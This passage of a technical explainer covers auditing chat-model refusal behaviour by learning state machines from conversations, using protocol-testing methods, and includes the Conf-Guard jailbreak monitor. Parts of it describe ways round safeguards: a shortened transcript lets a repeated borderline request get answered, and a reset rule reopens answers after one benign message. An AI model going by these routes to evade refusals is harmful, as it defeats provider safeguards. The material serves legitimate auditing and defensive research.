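Users also choose what to send next. Someone who continues after a refusal may ask for worse things than someone who was never refused, even if both messages fall into the same input class. The chat model would then seem to become stricter after a refusal when only the requests had changed. Recording more conversations does not correct this error. An active learner avoids it by sending the same messages after histories with and without a refusal, as Jordan did.

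### Combining logs with new queries

An auditor can still use a log to decide where active learning should begin, by loading suitable recorded conversations into the observation tree of L# before sending the first query. In the example where the third conversation stopped after h g, the tree has no record of what follows. A single new conversation, h g g, exposes the wrong transition. For a real model, the auditor would need to repeat that conversation several times.

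The machine that a passive learner builds can also help the auditor choose new queries. Nodes with many visits need only a few new conversations to check that the recorded rates hold when the auditor chooses the messages. Most of the queries can go to merges that the learner accepted with little data and to histories that users almost never create. If the log comes from an older version of the model, its rates are out of date, but suffixes that separated two histories in that version are still worth trying on the new one.

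Von Berg and Aichernig plan to explore combinations of active and passive algorithms. They think these are especially promising when knowledge of the system helps generate traces with safety-critical behaviour. AALpy contains both kinds of learner, so an auditor could first test a combination on the invented system or on Anthropic's model-switching rules.

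## How large the machines get, and when finite states do not fit

A chat model can take in only a limited number of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. If every conversation ends at that limit, there are finitely many possible transcripts, and a machine with one state per transcript reproduces the model exactly. Such a machine is far too large to use, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ transcripts of just 100 tokens.

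Grouping messages into classes reduces the number of possible input sequences, but ten classes still allow ten billion sequences of ten turns. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that checking a property for every sequence up to a given length can take about as many black-box queries as there are sequences, because any untested sequence could be the exception. An auditor can therefore only hope for a coarse machine in which many histories share a state, and how coarse it has to be depends partly on the budget.

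### A budget for ten states and ten input classes

Suppose an auditor wants to learn a machine with ten states and ten input classes, under these assumptions:

- The learner, L#, needs 400 output queries. That is four times the number of states times the number of classes, the top of the range L# needed on protocol models. The worst-case bound is about 1,000.
- Each query gets 56 replicates, enough to detect an effect as large as the 36.5 points that Jordan measured on Opus 5.
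- The final test suite allows for one extra state and uses two distinguishing suffixes, which makes 10 × 111 × 2 = 2,220 tests. The auditor runs each test twice.
- A conversation has six user messages of 100 tokens each, and each reply has 400 tokens.
- The provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written.

Learning then takes 22,400 conversations, and testing takes 4,440. In each conversation, the model writes 2,400 tokens and reads 8,100, because the caller resends the transcript with every message. The audit needs 161,040 replies and costs about $2,700. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

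| Change | Conversations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26,840 | $2,700 |
| 20 states | 53,680 | $5,400 |
| 20 input classes | 61,640 | $6,200 |
| Tests allow for two extra states | 66,840 | $6,700 |
| 12 messages per conversation | 26,840 | $7,800 |
| Effects half as large | 93,240 | $9,400 |

Small effects and long conversations raise the audit's cost the most. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of replicates, and doubling the number of messages makes the model process 4.2 times as much text. These increases multiply. An audit with 20 states, 20 classes, 12 messages and effects half as large costs about $113,000.

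These figures exclude the judge models. If two judges label every reply, the basic plan needs another 322,080 calls, though the judges can read much shorter texts. The plan also leaves a 5% risk of a large error in each of the 400 estimates. Keeping the risk of even one such error across all 400 below 5% takes 146 replicates per query and raises the cost to about $6,300.

Using a language model as the learner would not save money. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on identifying hidden yes-or-no automata with two input symbols, using output and equivalence queries. On automata with eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time, while L\* and TTT always succeeded. When the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded, it needed about 46% more queries than TTT. The most expensive runs cost around $50, and the longest took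 about 20 hours. Newer models may do better, but the classic algorithms cost almost nothing to run.

### Rate limits, charges and account checks

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send. At 50 requests a minute, the basic plan would take 54 hours, and the $113,000 version would take about two months. The longer an audit takes, the more likely the provider is to update the model partway through.

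Anthropic also charges for some requests to its Fable models that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says this is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks for biology, work on frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the categories in which Anthropic says false positives are rarest. In other categories, such as offensive cybersecurity, blocks before any output are free. If a classifier stops a reply partway, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far. If the conversation switches to an Opus model, the customer also pays for the Opus reply.

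These charges would hardly affect an audit of this size. At the assumed prices, a blocked sixth message would cost 1.3 cents and an answered one 2.3 cents, so 10,000 such blocks would cost $130.

A provider could also restrict the auditor's account. Claude already flags potentially harmful conversations for human review, and thousands of disallowed requests from one customer would look much like an attack. Losing access halfway would leave the observation table incomplete, so it makes sense to agree on the test with the provider beforehand. The provider should also confirm that the auditor's account has the same safeguards as an ordinary one, or the learned machine will describe a different system.

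### What researchers have extracted from neural networks

Most experiments on extracting automata from neural networks have used small networks trained on artificial languages. The researchers know the correct automaton for each language, so they can compare it with the one they extract.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L\* to recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers after each. They trained 180 networks on random languages that had three or five symbols and whose smallest automata had five or ten states. In every group of networks that had learned its languages perfectly, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all the test strings, including random strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the network's state space into regions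 in advance, produced automata averaging between about 17,000 and 103,000 states from the same networks.

Extraction gave worse results on poorly trained networks. For two groups of networks with accuracies of 91% and 94% on ten-state languages, the extracted automata averaged 68 and 76 states and agreed with the networks on 88% to 97% of strings. The smaller networks did not properly learn languages with ten states and ten symbols, and extraction had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

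One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found strings that the network misclassified, such as "25.net". L\* then produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. A growing automaton can therefore mean that the system never learned a simple rule.

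A small machine can also be misleading. When Weiss and colleagues removed the steps that made their search for counterexamples more thorough, most of the extracted automata shrank to about two states, and their agreement with the networks fell to between 55% and 75%. An auditor who reports a two-state model of refusals should therefore also report how thoroughly they searched for counterexamples.

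Much of this work relied on access to the networks' internal vectors. But for the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of languages with at most five states, testing up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query was enough, and an outside auditor could run tests like these.

Transformers, the networks behind current chat models, have no vector that they update symbol by symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, got around this by training a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and internal representations, then extracting an automaton from the recurrent network. Their transformers were encoders, which classify a whole string instead of writing a continuation. Most of their 16 languages had fewer than ten states.

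The transformer learned 11 of these languages. The automata agreed with it on every test string for eight of them and on 95% to 99% of strings for the other three. On four languages that the transformer had not learned, agreement was only 69% to 76%, and some of the automata grew to around 30 states, including one for binary numbers divisible by three, a language that needs only three states. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer had memorised particular sequences instead of learning the rule.

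On the remaining language, parity, the automaton agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time, although the transformer's answers were no better than chance. The transformer may have given nearly the same answer to every string, which an automaton can easily copy. High agreement therefore shows that the automaton describes the transformer, but not that the transformer has learned parity.

In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) came closer to a chat model by learning probabilistic automata from GPT-2. They used a second automaton to restrict which symbols GPT-2 could output at each step. Their learner, Omit-Zero, adapts an earlier algorithm, QNT, to skip continuations with zero probability.

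In one experiment, Carrasco and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to writing numbers between 0 and 1 with the ten digits. Statistical tests on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between GPT-2's numbers and the learned automaton's. The fit was worse when they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, about a hundred times as many symbols. The two sets of numbers still matched when sorted into ten bins, but they clearly differed with 20 bins, and their lengths did not match either.

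Small changes in how the experimenters converted symbols to text also changed the automaton. In another experiment, GPT-2 completed a sentence about what a man had trained in, and the automaton kept only the two most likely subjects. These were medicine and engineering if each word started with a space, and art and mathematics if it did not. A mapper for a chat model could cause similar differences.

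Later work has extended these methods more in theory than in scale. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles networks whose inputs come from very large or infinite alphabets. Agarwal and colleagues give a procedure that approximates a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, which gives each string a number instead of a yes or no. The resources it needs grow exponentially with string length, and they have not run it on a real transformer. None of these experiments recovered a machine from unrestricted conversation.

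### Machines for industrial software

Models of industrial components show how large a useful machine can be. The lithography models that Kruger and colleagues used have up to 289 states and many inputs, most of which often lead to a state where nothing further happens. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* adds a set of safety monitors with 21 to 75 states and 18 to 325 inputs.

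These systems give the same answer every time, so the learner doesn't need to repeat each query. Under the assumptions of the ten-state budget, a chat machine with 289 states and ten input classes would cost about $78,000 to learn. Its table would have 2,890 cells, too many for a person to read, although software could still check it.

The number of states also depends on how the researcher prepares the data. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) compares a full method with a reduced version. For one system, the full method produced a model with 3 states and the reduced version produced one with 290, although both used the same merging algorithm and a five-symbol alphabet. A state count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mapper that produced it.

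### Counting, drift and recall

Some simple behaviours need very large machines, and counting is the standard example. Suppose a chat model refuses borderline requests whenever the conversation contains more disallowed requests than benign ones. The machine has to record the difference between the two counts, which can take 21 values within the first ten turns and 101 within the first fifty. If conversations can be any length, no finite machine can represent this behaviour.

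Weiss and colleagues observed this with balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. L\* kept proposing larger automata, each correct to a greater nesting depth, and reached depth eight within 400 seconds. The last counterexamples from one of the networks included an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which showed where the network's own rule broke down.

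Gradual drift causes a different problem because the machine needs separate states to count turns. Suppose the compliance rate for borderline requests falls by one percentage point per turn, from 60% to 10%. An exact machine needs 51 states. Dividing the range into five bands reduces this only to about 41, because each of the first four bands lasts ten turns and needs ten states. The last band needs only one state because the machine never leaves it. If an earlier band had only one state, a repeated message would either move the machine out of the band on the first turn or never move it out.

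The difficulty most relevant to refusals may be the model's recall of earlier topics. With the 35 classes of institution in Jordan's requests, a machine that tracks only the last refused class needs 36 states, including one for no refusal yet. If refusing a class changes how the model treats that class for the rest of the conversation, the machine needs a state for every possible set of refused classes, or about 34 billion states.

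### Registers, grammars and hidden states

A register automaton has a finite set of states and a few storage places, called registers, whose contents it can compare with the current input. It could represent the model's memory of the last refused topic with two states and one register. *Model Learning* (2019), a survey, lists several methods for learning such automata. The mapper could also store the topic, as described earlier, but then the auditor has to know in advance what to store. A register learner infers what to store from the model's answers, but it still needs a mapper that reports each message's topic and gives messages on the same topic exactly the same value.

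A machine can count using a counter or a stack, which stores symbols and returns the most recent one first. Context-free grammars have the same power as machines with a stack and can describe parentheses nested to any depth. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) is about learning one class of these grammars. Weiss and colleagues also mention a method by Yellin and Weiss that infers a grammar from the series of growing automata that L\* proposes. These models would be worth trying if a learned machine for refusals kept growing in a regular pattern.

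Hidden Markov models (HMMs) are a natural choice for apparent drift, because two states are enough to produce what looks like a gradual change. An HMM moves between a few states at random, and each state produces outputs with fixed probabilities, so the outputs do not reveal the state directly. Suppose a chat model starts in a relaxed state, where it grants 60% of borderline requests. On each turn, it has a 5% chance of moving permanently to a guarded state, where it grants 10%. Averaged over many conversations, compliance falls smoothly from 60% to 40% after ten turns, 28% after twenty and 14% after fifty.

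A tester can distinguish jumps between states from real drift by saving several ten-turn transcripts and sending the same borderline request to many copies of each. If every conversation drifts in the same way, all the transcripts should give about 40% compliance. If the model jumps between states, some transcripts should give 60% and others 10%. The transcript holds everything that carries over between turns, so reading the turns before and after a jump might show what caused it.

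### Low-rank models

L\* finds a small machine when many rows of its observation table are equal. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a similar table with a weaker requirement, that each row be a weighted sum of a few basic rows. The number of basic rows needed is the rank of the table.

Their table, the extended logit matrix, contains numbers instead of labels. Each row is a history *h*, and each column combines a possible future *f* with a next token *z*. The entry is

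*L*(*z* | *hf*) = log P(*z* | *hf*) − average over all tokens *z*′ of log P(*z*′ | *hf*)

where P(*z* | *hf*) is the probability that the model writes *z* after *h* followed by *f*. These centred log probabilities are a form of logits, the scores from which a language model calculates its token probabilities. If the columns include every future up to some length, a row contains everything needed to predict how the model will continue after that history.

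Gradual drift fits this description well. Suppose each history has a willingness *x*, and the entry in column *c* is *a*(*c*) + *b*(*c*)*x*. Each value of *x* gives a different row, so a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each value. But every row is a combination of the same two rows, *a* and *b*, so the rank is at most two.

Golowich and colleagues calculated parts of this matrix for several open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. To limit its size, they usually included only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They calculated the singular values, which measure how much each further rank contributes to the matrix. The *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to *i*^(−α), with α ≈ 0.536 for OLMo-7b, and the exponent stayed about the same for smaller parts of the matrix.

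When the exponent α is above ½, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix becomes, but below ½ the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. This is because the error left after keeping the first *r* singular values depends on the sum of *i*^(−2α) over all larger *i*, which stays finite for an unlimited matrix only if α is above ½. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

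However, the exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the same power law continued, a rank of roughly 9,000 would account for half of the matrix's total squared size, and reaching 90% would take a rank in the tens of trillions. The result is evidence that a compact model can approximate a language model, but not that a small model can reproduce one exactly.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model has logit rank at most *d* exactly when a simple recurrent system whose state is *d* numbers can reproduce it. At each step, the system multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and the position, then calculates the next token's probabilities from the result. The system resembles a finite-state machine, except that its states are points in *d*-dimensional space.

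*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns such a system in polynomial time. It must query the logits after sequences of its choice, because learning from samples alone is probably infeasible even for some models of rank two. The proof also requires the approximation error to fall much faster with the rank *d* than it does in practice. For OLMo2-1b, the error fell roughly as *d*^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned a rank-4,000 model of a very small story-writing network, and the model produced readable but clumsy sentences.

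Many providers of commercial chat models return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An auditor could build a smaller matrix from labels, with the log-odds of compliance in each cell, but would have to estimate every entry from replicates. These estimates are poor for rare replies. If none of 56 replicates complies, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%, so the log-odds could be anything below about −2.9. Random errors in the estimates also raise the apparent rank. No matrix of this kind appears to have been published for refusals, so nobody knows whether a low-rank model would describe them better than a finite-state machine.

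### Whether a model has the machine's states

A machine can predict nearly every next reply and still have the wrong states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, predicts a valid next move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

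"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state of the correct automaton and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them in the automaton with those that separate them in the model. This test's recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct.

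Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The table gives results for models trained on three kinds of route. A perfect score is 1.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
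| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The errors mattered when the route changed. When random detours replaced 10% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model was unaffected at that rate. It could tell different locations apart but often treated two routes to the same place differently. A learner given such a model would tend to split a single state into several.

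Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. Correct answers alone therefore do not show that a model tracks the state, though these models are old and current ones may score higher.

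In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), a transformer predicted valid symbols 98.3% of the time for one formal language, but its internal representations did not clearly separate the states of the correct automaton. They did for two languages that it predicted perfectly.

An auditor can use the same tests on refusals, but has to interpret them differently. Vafa and colleagues know the correct automaton and test the model against it. In an audit, the learned machine may be wrong, so a failed compression test means that the machine has merged histories that the chat model treats differently.

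For the invented three-state system, the two-state machine that merges Wary with Locked predicts every label correctly for 80 of the 81 four-turn sequences. But it places 40 of those sequences in its second state, and in the real system 21 of the 40 lead to Wary and 19 to Locked. If the auditor draws two of the 40 at random and sends b then g after each, the final replies differ 51% of the time. A handful of such pairs would expose an error that most random four-turn tests miss.

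With a real chat model, queries must be repeated after both histories in each pair. Drawing the pairs evenly from all the machine's states, as Vafa and colleagues do, keeps the test from concentrating on the start state, where ordinary conversations mostly stay.

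## Auditing and repairing a model with a learned machine

An auditor can use a learned machine to compute the answers to some questions that would otherwise take thousands of conversations, such as whether any sequence of messages makes a model refuse borderline requests permanently. The evidence that this works comes from security protocols rather than chat models. Researchers have used learned machines to find flaws in protocol software for more than a decade, and have learned new machines from the repaired software to check the repairs.

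### What learned machines found in security software

De Ruiter and Poll learned machines from nine TLS implementations in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015). A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys by exchanging messages in a set order. The learner could send up to eight types of message in any order. The machines learned from servers had 6 to 16 states, and each took between a few minutes and just over eight hours to learn.

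De Ruiter and Poll then inspected each machine for unnecessary states and for unexpected paths to the point where the server exchanges data. They found new flaws in three implementations.

| Implementation | Flaw | States with the flaw | States in a later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | A message meant to keep the connection alive erased the server's record of the handshake, which weakened a later check for tampering | 12 | 7 |
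| Java Secure Socket Extension | The client could skip the step that switches on its encryption, and the server then accepted unencrypted data | 9 | 9 |
| OpenSSL | An extra message after the handshake made both directions use the same keys | 11 | 10 |

The developers fixed all three flaws, and de Ruiter and Poll confirmed the GnuTLS and Java fixes by learning state machines from the new versions. The Java machine had nine states before and after the fix, so counting states would not have revealed the flaw or the repair.

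In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used a much larger alphabet of 94 message types. They learned 33 machines from ten SSH servers to check whether the servers end the connection after any unnecessary message during the handshake, as strict key exchange requires. Seven of the ten servers broke this rule, and two of them had severe vulnerabilities.

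One of the two was in the SSH server of Erlang, a platform common in network devices. The machine learned from it changed state when the client sent messages from a later phase during the handshake, although the server sent no reply. Following this up by hand, Bäumer and colleagues found that an attacker could run commands on the server without logging in. The other was in Tectia SSH. Learning had not finished when the researchers stopped it after an hour, but the last hypothesis still helped them find the flaw. An incomplete machine can therefore be enough to find a fault, but it cannot show that none exists. Both vendors have since released corrected versions.

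Bäumer and colleagues also designed their tests around the rule. They inserted up to two extra messages at every possible position in the correct four-message handshake, which gave 133,011 sequences. Learning OpenSSH took 206 seconds with these tests and some random ones, compared with 53 minutes with random tests alone, and both approaches found all six states of the handshake. An auditor could do the same with an ordinary conversation. In the invented three-state system, inserting up to two messages into the conversation b g gives at most 64 sequences, including hhbg, which exposes the Locked state.

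### What protocols have that chat models lack

The TLS and SSH standards describe which messages may follow which, so de Ruiter and Poll could treat every superfluous state as suspicious. In a chat model, an extra state may be intended, such as one in which the model is more cautious after a disallowed request. Some product rules are public, such as Anthropic's rules for switching between models, but no standard lists the correct reply to a borderline request after every possible history. An auditor therefore has to write the rules before checking whether the model follows them.

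Protocol software also usually gives the same reply to the same messages. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) learned from live internet servers whose answers varied because of network delays and because differently configured servers shared an address. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, the learner repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common result. Learning finished for only 22% of the 5,851 servers that supported TLS, and the unfinished runs had many more contradictions. An auditor can't use this method unchanged, because a chat model's answers vary by design and a majority vote would usually record a refusal when the model complies 30% of the time.

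The third advantage is the small alphabet. A TLS tester can take the message types from the standard, while an auditor of a chat model has to construct input classes and check that their members behave alike. De Ruiter and Poll's method would miss errors in how software reads the contents of a message. Similarly, a chat audit would miss a difference between two messages in the same class unless a test compared them.

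### Checking a stated rule

Suppose the provider of the three-state system promises that a benign turn restores normal service. To check this, the auditor must first state the promise precisely, for example as "the system answers any borderline request that directly follows a benign message".

A model checker, a program that searches a machine for violations of a rule, then tracks both the machine's state and whether the last message was benign. This gives six combinations, five of which a conversation can reach. When the state is Locked and the last message was benign, the system refuses a borderline request, which breaks the rule. The shortest sequence that breaks it is hhbg.

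The result is only as reliable as the learned machine. The earlier two-state hypothesis merges Wary with Locked, so every benign message leads back to Open and the rule holds. An auditor who checked only that machine would wrongly conclude that the provider's promise holds.

With a real chat model, the rule also needs a numerical threshold. It might require the model to answer at least half of the borderline requests that follow a benign message. If the machine predicts a lower rate after some history, the auditor can run 56 new conversations with that history. If the model complies in 18 or fewer, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the true rate is below one half.

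Some plausible rules would fail immediately. In Jordan's main experiment, a harmless question lowered compliance in the next reply on all nine models, which would break a rule a provider might set that such questions leave the next reply unaffected.

### Replaying violations on the real system

In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) proposed using the model checker to search each hypothesis the learner produces for rule violations, instead of waiting for the final machine.

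- If there is one, the tester replays the sequence on the real system. If the outputs match the prediction, the violation is real. Otherwise the sequence is a counterexample, and the learner uses it to correct the hypothesis.
- If there is none, the tester looks for a counterexample with ordinary conformance tests. The cycle repeats until these tests find nothing or the budget runs out.

The three-state system illustrates both cases. Suppose the auditor adds a second rule, that the system refuses a borderline request sent directly after a disallowed one. The L# algorithm's first hypothesis has only one state and predicts that the system will answer such a request, so the hypothesis breaks the rule on the sequence hg. When the tester replays hg, the system refuses, so the system obeys the rule here and the hypothesis is wrong. Correcting the hypothesis adds a second state.

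The two-state hypothesis satisfies both rules, so the tester moves on to conformance tests. In one of these, hhbg, the system refuses at the end, which breaks the rule about benign turns. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that checks every reply against the rules as soon as it arrives. The monitor would report this violation before the learner had added Locked to its machine.

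Pellen and colleagues tested black-box checking on 77 machines that earlier studies had learned from real protocol software and industrial controllers. The machines broke 310 rules in total, and an average run found 278 of these violations. For the 118 violations in systems that could be learned completely, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that full learning took, and never more than 53%. When a system obeyed the rules, it needed almost as many queries as full learning, because the learner still had to search the whole system.

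The ten-state audit budgeted earlier required 22,400 conversations for learning. If the 3% figure applied here, finding a violation would take about 700 conversations. This estimate is optimistic because all 77 machines were deterministic and the experiments ran on simulations of them.

Peled and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic and that the tester can reset it, knows its possible inputs, and knows an upper limit on its number of states. A new conversation provides the reset, and the mapper provides the inputs. Without a limit on the number of states, the procedure can still run for as long as the auditor can pay for queries, and any violation it confirms is real. But if it finds none, a longer conversation may still trigger one.

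Randomness makes the replay more important, because a search through hundreds of estimated rates will find some that look bad by chance. The replay should use only new conversations, with messages the learner has not yet sent, drawn from the same input classes.

### States with no way out

A program can find traps by listing which states can be reached from each state by some sequence of messages. In the three-state machine, Open and Wary lead to each other, but all three transitions from Locked return to Locked. Locked is therefore a trap, and hh is the shortest sequence that leads to it.

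Traps also occur in real software. De Ruiter and Poll found that sending certain messages before the handshake put a server using the NSS library into a state where the connection stayed open but nothing more happened.

Whether a state is a trap depends on the inputs the auditor includes. In the earlier machine for Anthropic's model switching, a conversation with a flagged request stays on Opus forever if the only inputs are messages. Selecting Fable again moves the conversation off Opus only briefly, and the user has to edit out the flagged text to leave Opus for good. The auditor should include such actions before reporting a trap, because they may be what an affected user needs to know.

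No number of failed attempts to leave a state can prove that it is a trap, since a single later success would disprove it. If each benign message in Locked had a 2% chance of restoring normal service, a conversation with ten benign messages would get out 18% of the time, and one with fifty 64% of the time. A careful report would therefore state how many conversations the auditor ran from the suspected trap and how long they were.

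A trap in a chat model may also be partial. If compliance falls to 5% after some history and stays there, a user would hardly notice the difference from a complete lock. The auditor can set a threshold in advance and look for sets of states in which compliance never rises above it.

### Comparing two versions

To find out what an update changed, an auditor can learn a machine from each version, using the same mapper and judge. The auditor can then search the two machines in parallel for an input sequence that produces different outputs, trying shorter sequences first to find the shortest one.

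Suppose a new version of the invented system no longer locks, so that a second disallowed request leaves it in Wary. The search again finds hhbg, which produces R R C R in the old version and R R C C in the new one. Every shorter sequence gives the same labels in both versions, so a comparison limited to three-turn conversations would miss the change. Peled and colleagues note that two different machines with *n* states always differ on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. For machines with up to three states, five messages are therefore enough to reveal any difference.

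The auditor should then run the sequence on both versions, if the provider still offers the old one. Measured compliance rates will always differ a little, so the auditor needs to set the smallest difference that the search counts, based on what they consider important. The search stops at the first such difference, but the auditor can continue it through the remaining pairs of states to find the others.

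Researchers have made similar comparisons of protocol software on a large scale. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned machines from more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations and used them to identify which version a server runs. De Ruiter and Poll learned four successive versions of OpenSSL and found that the number of states fell from 16 to 11, then 10, then 7.

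Relearning the whole machine after every update to the chat model would take many queries. Peled and Yannakakis consider systems that no longer match their models, for instance because they were recently modified, and use the results of failed checks to learn how to update the models. An auditor could similarly start by rerunning the conversations that established the old machine's transitions, then relearn the parts that have changed. The auditor would still need new tests to find any new states that those conversations don't reach.

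### Conversations that cover every transition

A learned machine can also provide a small set of test conversations for each new release. The three-state machine has nine transitions, and one conversation of ten messages covers them all: b g h g b h h b g h. The conversation enters Wary twice because two transitions lead out of that state. The expected labels are C C R R C R R C R R.

The order of the last three messages matters. If they are g h b instead of b g h, the conversation still uses all nine transitions, but the version without a lock gives the same labels as the version with one, so the tester can't tell that the lock has disappeared. Covering a transition checks the reply it produces, but not the state it leads to. To check that state, the tester has to send a distinguishing suffix after the transition, as conformance tests do.

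One long conversation is also a poor way to test a model that samples its replies. An unexpected answer at the third turn may change everything that follows, and then the tester can't tell which later transitions the conversation covered. Nine shorter conversations, one for each transition, are easier to repeat and interpret.

Unlike a benchmark of single prompts, such a test set covers situations where an earlier turn matters. The auditor can also run the most replicates on transitions where a mistake would do the most harm.

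### Monitoring with and without a machine

Auditing a model before release is different from watching live conversations for attacks. A detector can do the latter without a learned machine. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes one such detector, designed to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to provide what its safeguards should withhold.

Conf-Guard scores a conversation's safety after each turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to or below a threshold. In its main setting, it scores each reply before the user sees it. One part of the score comes from an existing jailbreak classifier. Another part measures how unusual the latest turn is by averaging its distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of benign conversations.

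To set the threshold, the developer collects *n* attack conversations and marks the first unsafe reply in each. Each attack has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. The developer chooses a target γ, such as 95%, and sets the actual threshold just high enough to stop at least γ(*n* + 1) of the *n* attacks. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold has to stop at least 58.

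Conf-Guard is guaranteed to stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ, because the new attack is equally likely to take any place when all *n* + 1 attacks are ranked by the threshold they require. The guarantee holds however good or bad the score is, but with a poor score Conf-Guard will also stop many harmless conversations. With fewer than 19 attacks, it can reach a target of 95% only by stopping every conversation at the start.

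Zhang and colleagues compared Conf-Guard with six existing classifiers, setting each to stop 5% of benign conversations. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the user still saw at least one unsafe reply. In the "compliant" sets, the researchers told the model under attack to put compliance before safety.

| Attack set | Conf-Guard | Best existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on GPT-5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
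| Automated attacks on GPT-5, compliant | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compliant | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Human-written attacks | 19.8 | 31.4 |
| Human-written attacks, compliant | 47.2 | 56.2 |

The last row shows the limits of the guarantee. A developer could still set the system to stop 95% of those attacks, but it would then end far more than 5% of benign conversations. The guarantee also assumes that new attacks come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies that were not in the calibration data, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

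A learned machine offers no comparable guarantee against attacks, so it is a poor replacement for such a detector. In the earlier work on agents, adding a machine's states to a failure predictor improved predictions only slightly over using features of the sequence alone. A machine could instead help monitor the safeguards. If the system refuses a harmless user's borderline request because the conversation is in Locked, there is no attack for a jailbreak detector to flag. A monitor that tracks the machine's state could record how many conversations enter Locked and whether the refusal rate in each state still matches the rate measured in the audit.

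A developer could also include the current state of a learned machine in Conf-Guard's score and measure whether Conf-Guard then stops fewer benign conversations. Conf-Guard's guarantee would still hold as long as the developer chooses the score independently of the calibration attacks. An auditor should also learn a machine of the combined system, since ending a conversation creates a state that no further message can leave.

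### Changing the surrounding system

When an audit finds an unwanted transition, the easiest repair may be to change the application instead of the model. An application that uses a stateless API chooses which earlier turns to send, so it can change how the system depends on history without retraining.

A developer who wants to remove Locked from the three-state system could add a reset rule. After the system answers a benign message, the application deletes the earlier refused requests and their refusals from the transcript. The sequence hhbg then gives R R C C. The repaired system behaves exactly like the two-state machine that merged Wary with Locked, and version comparison would confirm the change. The drawback is that a user who has sent two disallowed requests needs only one benign message to get borderline requests answered again.

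Another option is to send the model only the last two turns before the new message. This also removes the lock in hhbg, because only h b precedes the final request. But in Wary, the original system refuses all four requests in h g g g, while with the shorter history it answers the last one, because the disallowed request is no longer in the transcript. A user could therefore get an answer by repeating the same borderline request. A developer who tested only hhbg would miss this problem.

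A third option is to change a filter's threshold. A less sensitive filter would block fewer harmless messages but let through more harmful ones in every state. If the problem arises only after certain histories, the developer could make the threshold depend on the state, though the filter would then rely on the learned machine, which may be wrong.

### Retraining on selected conversations

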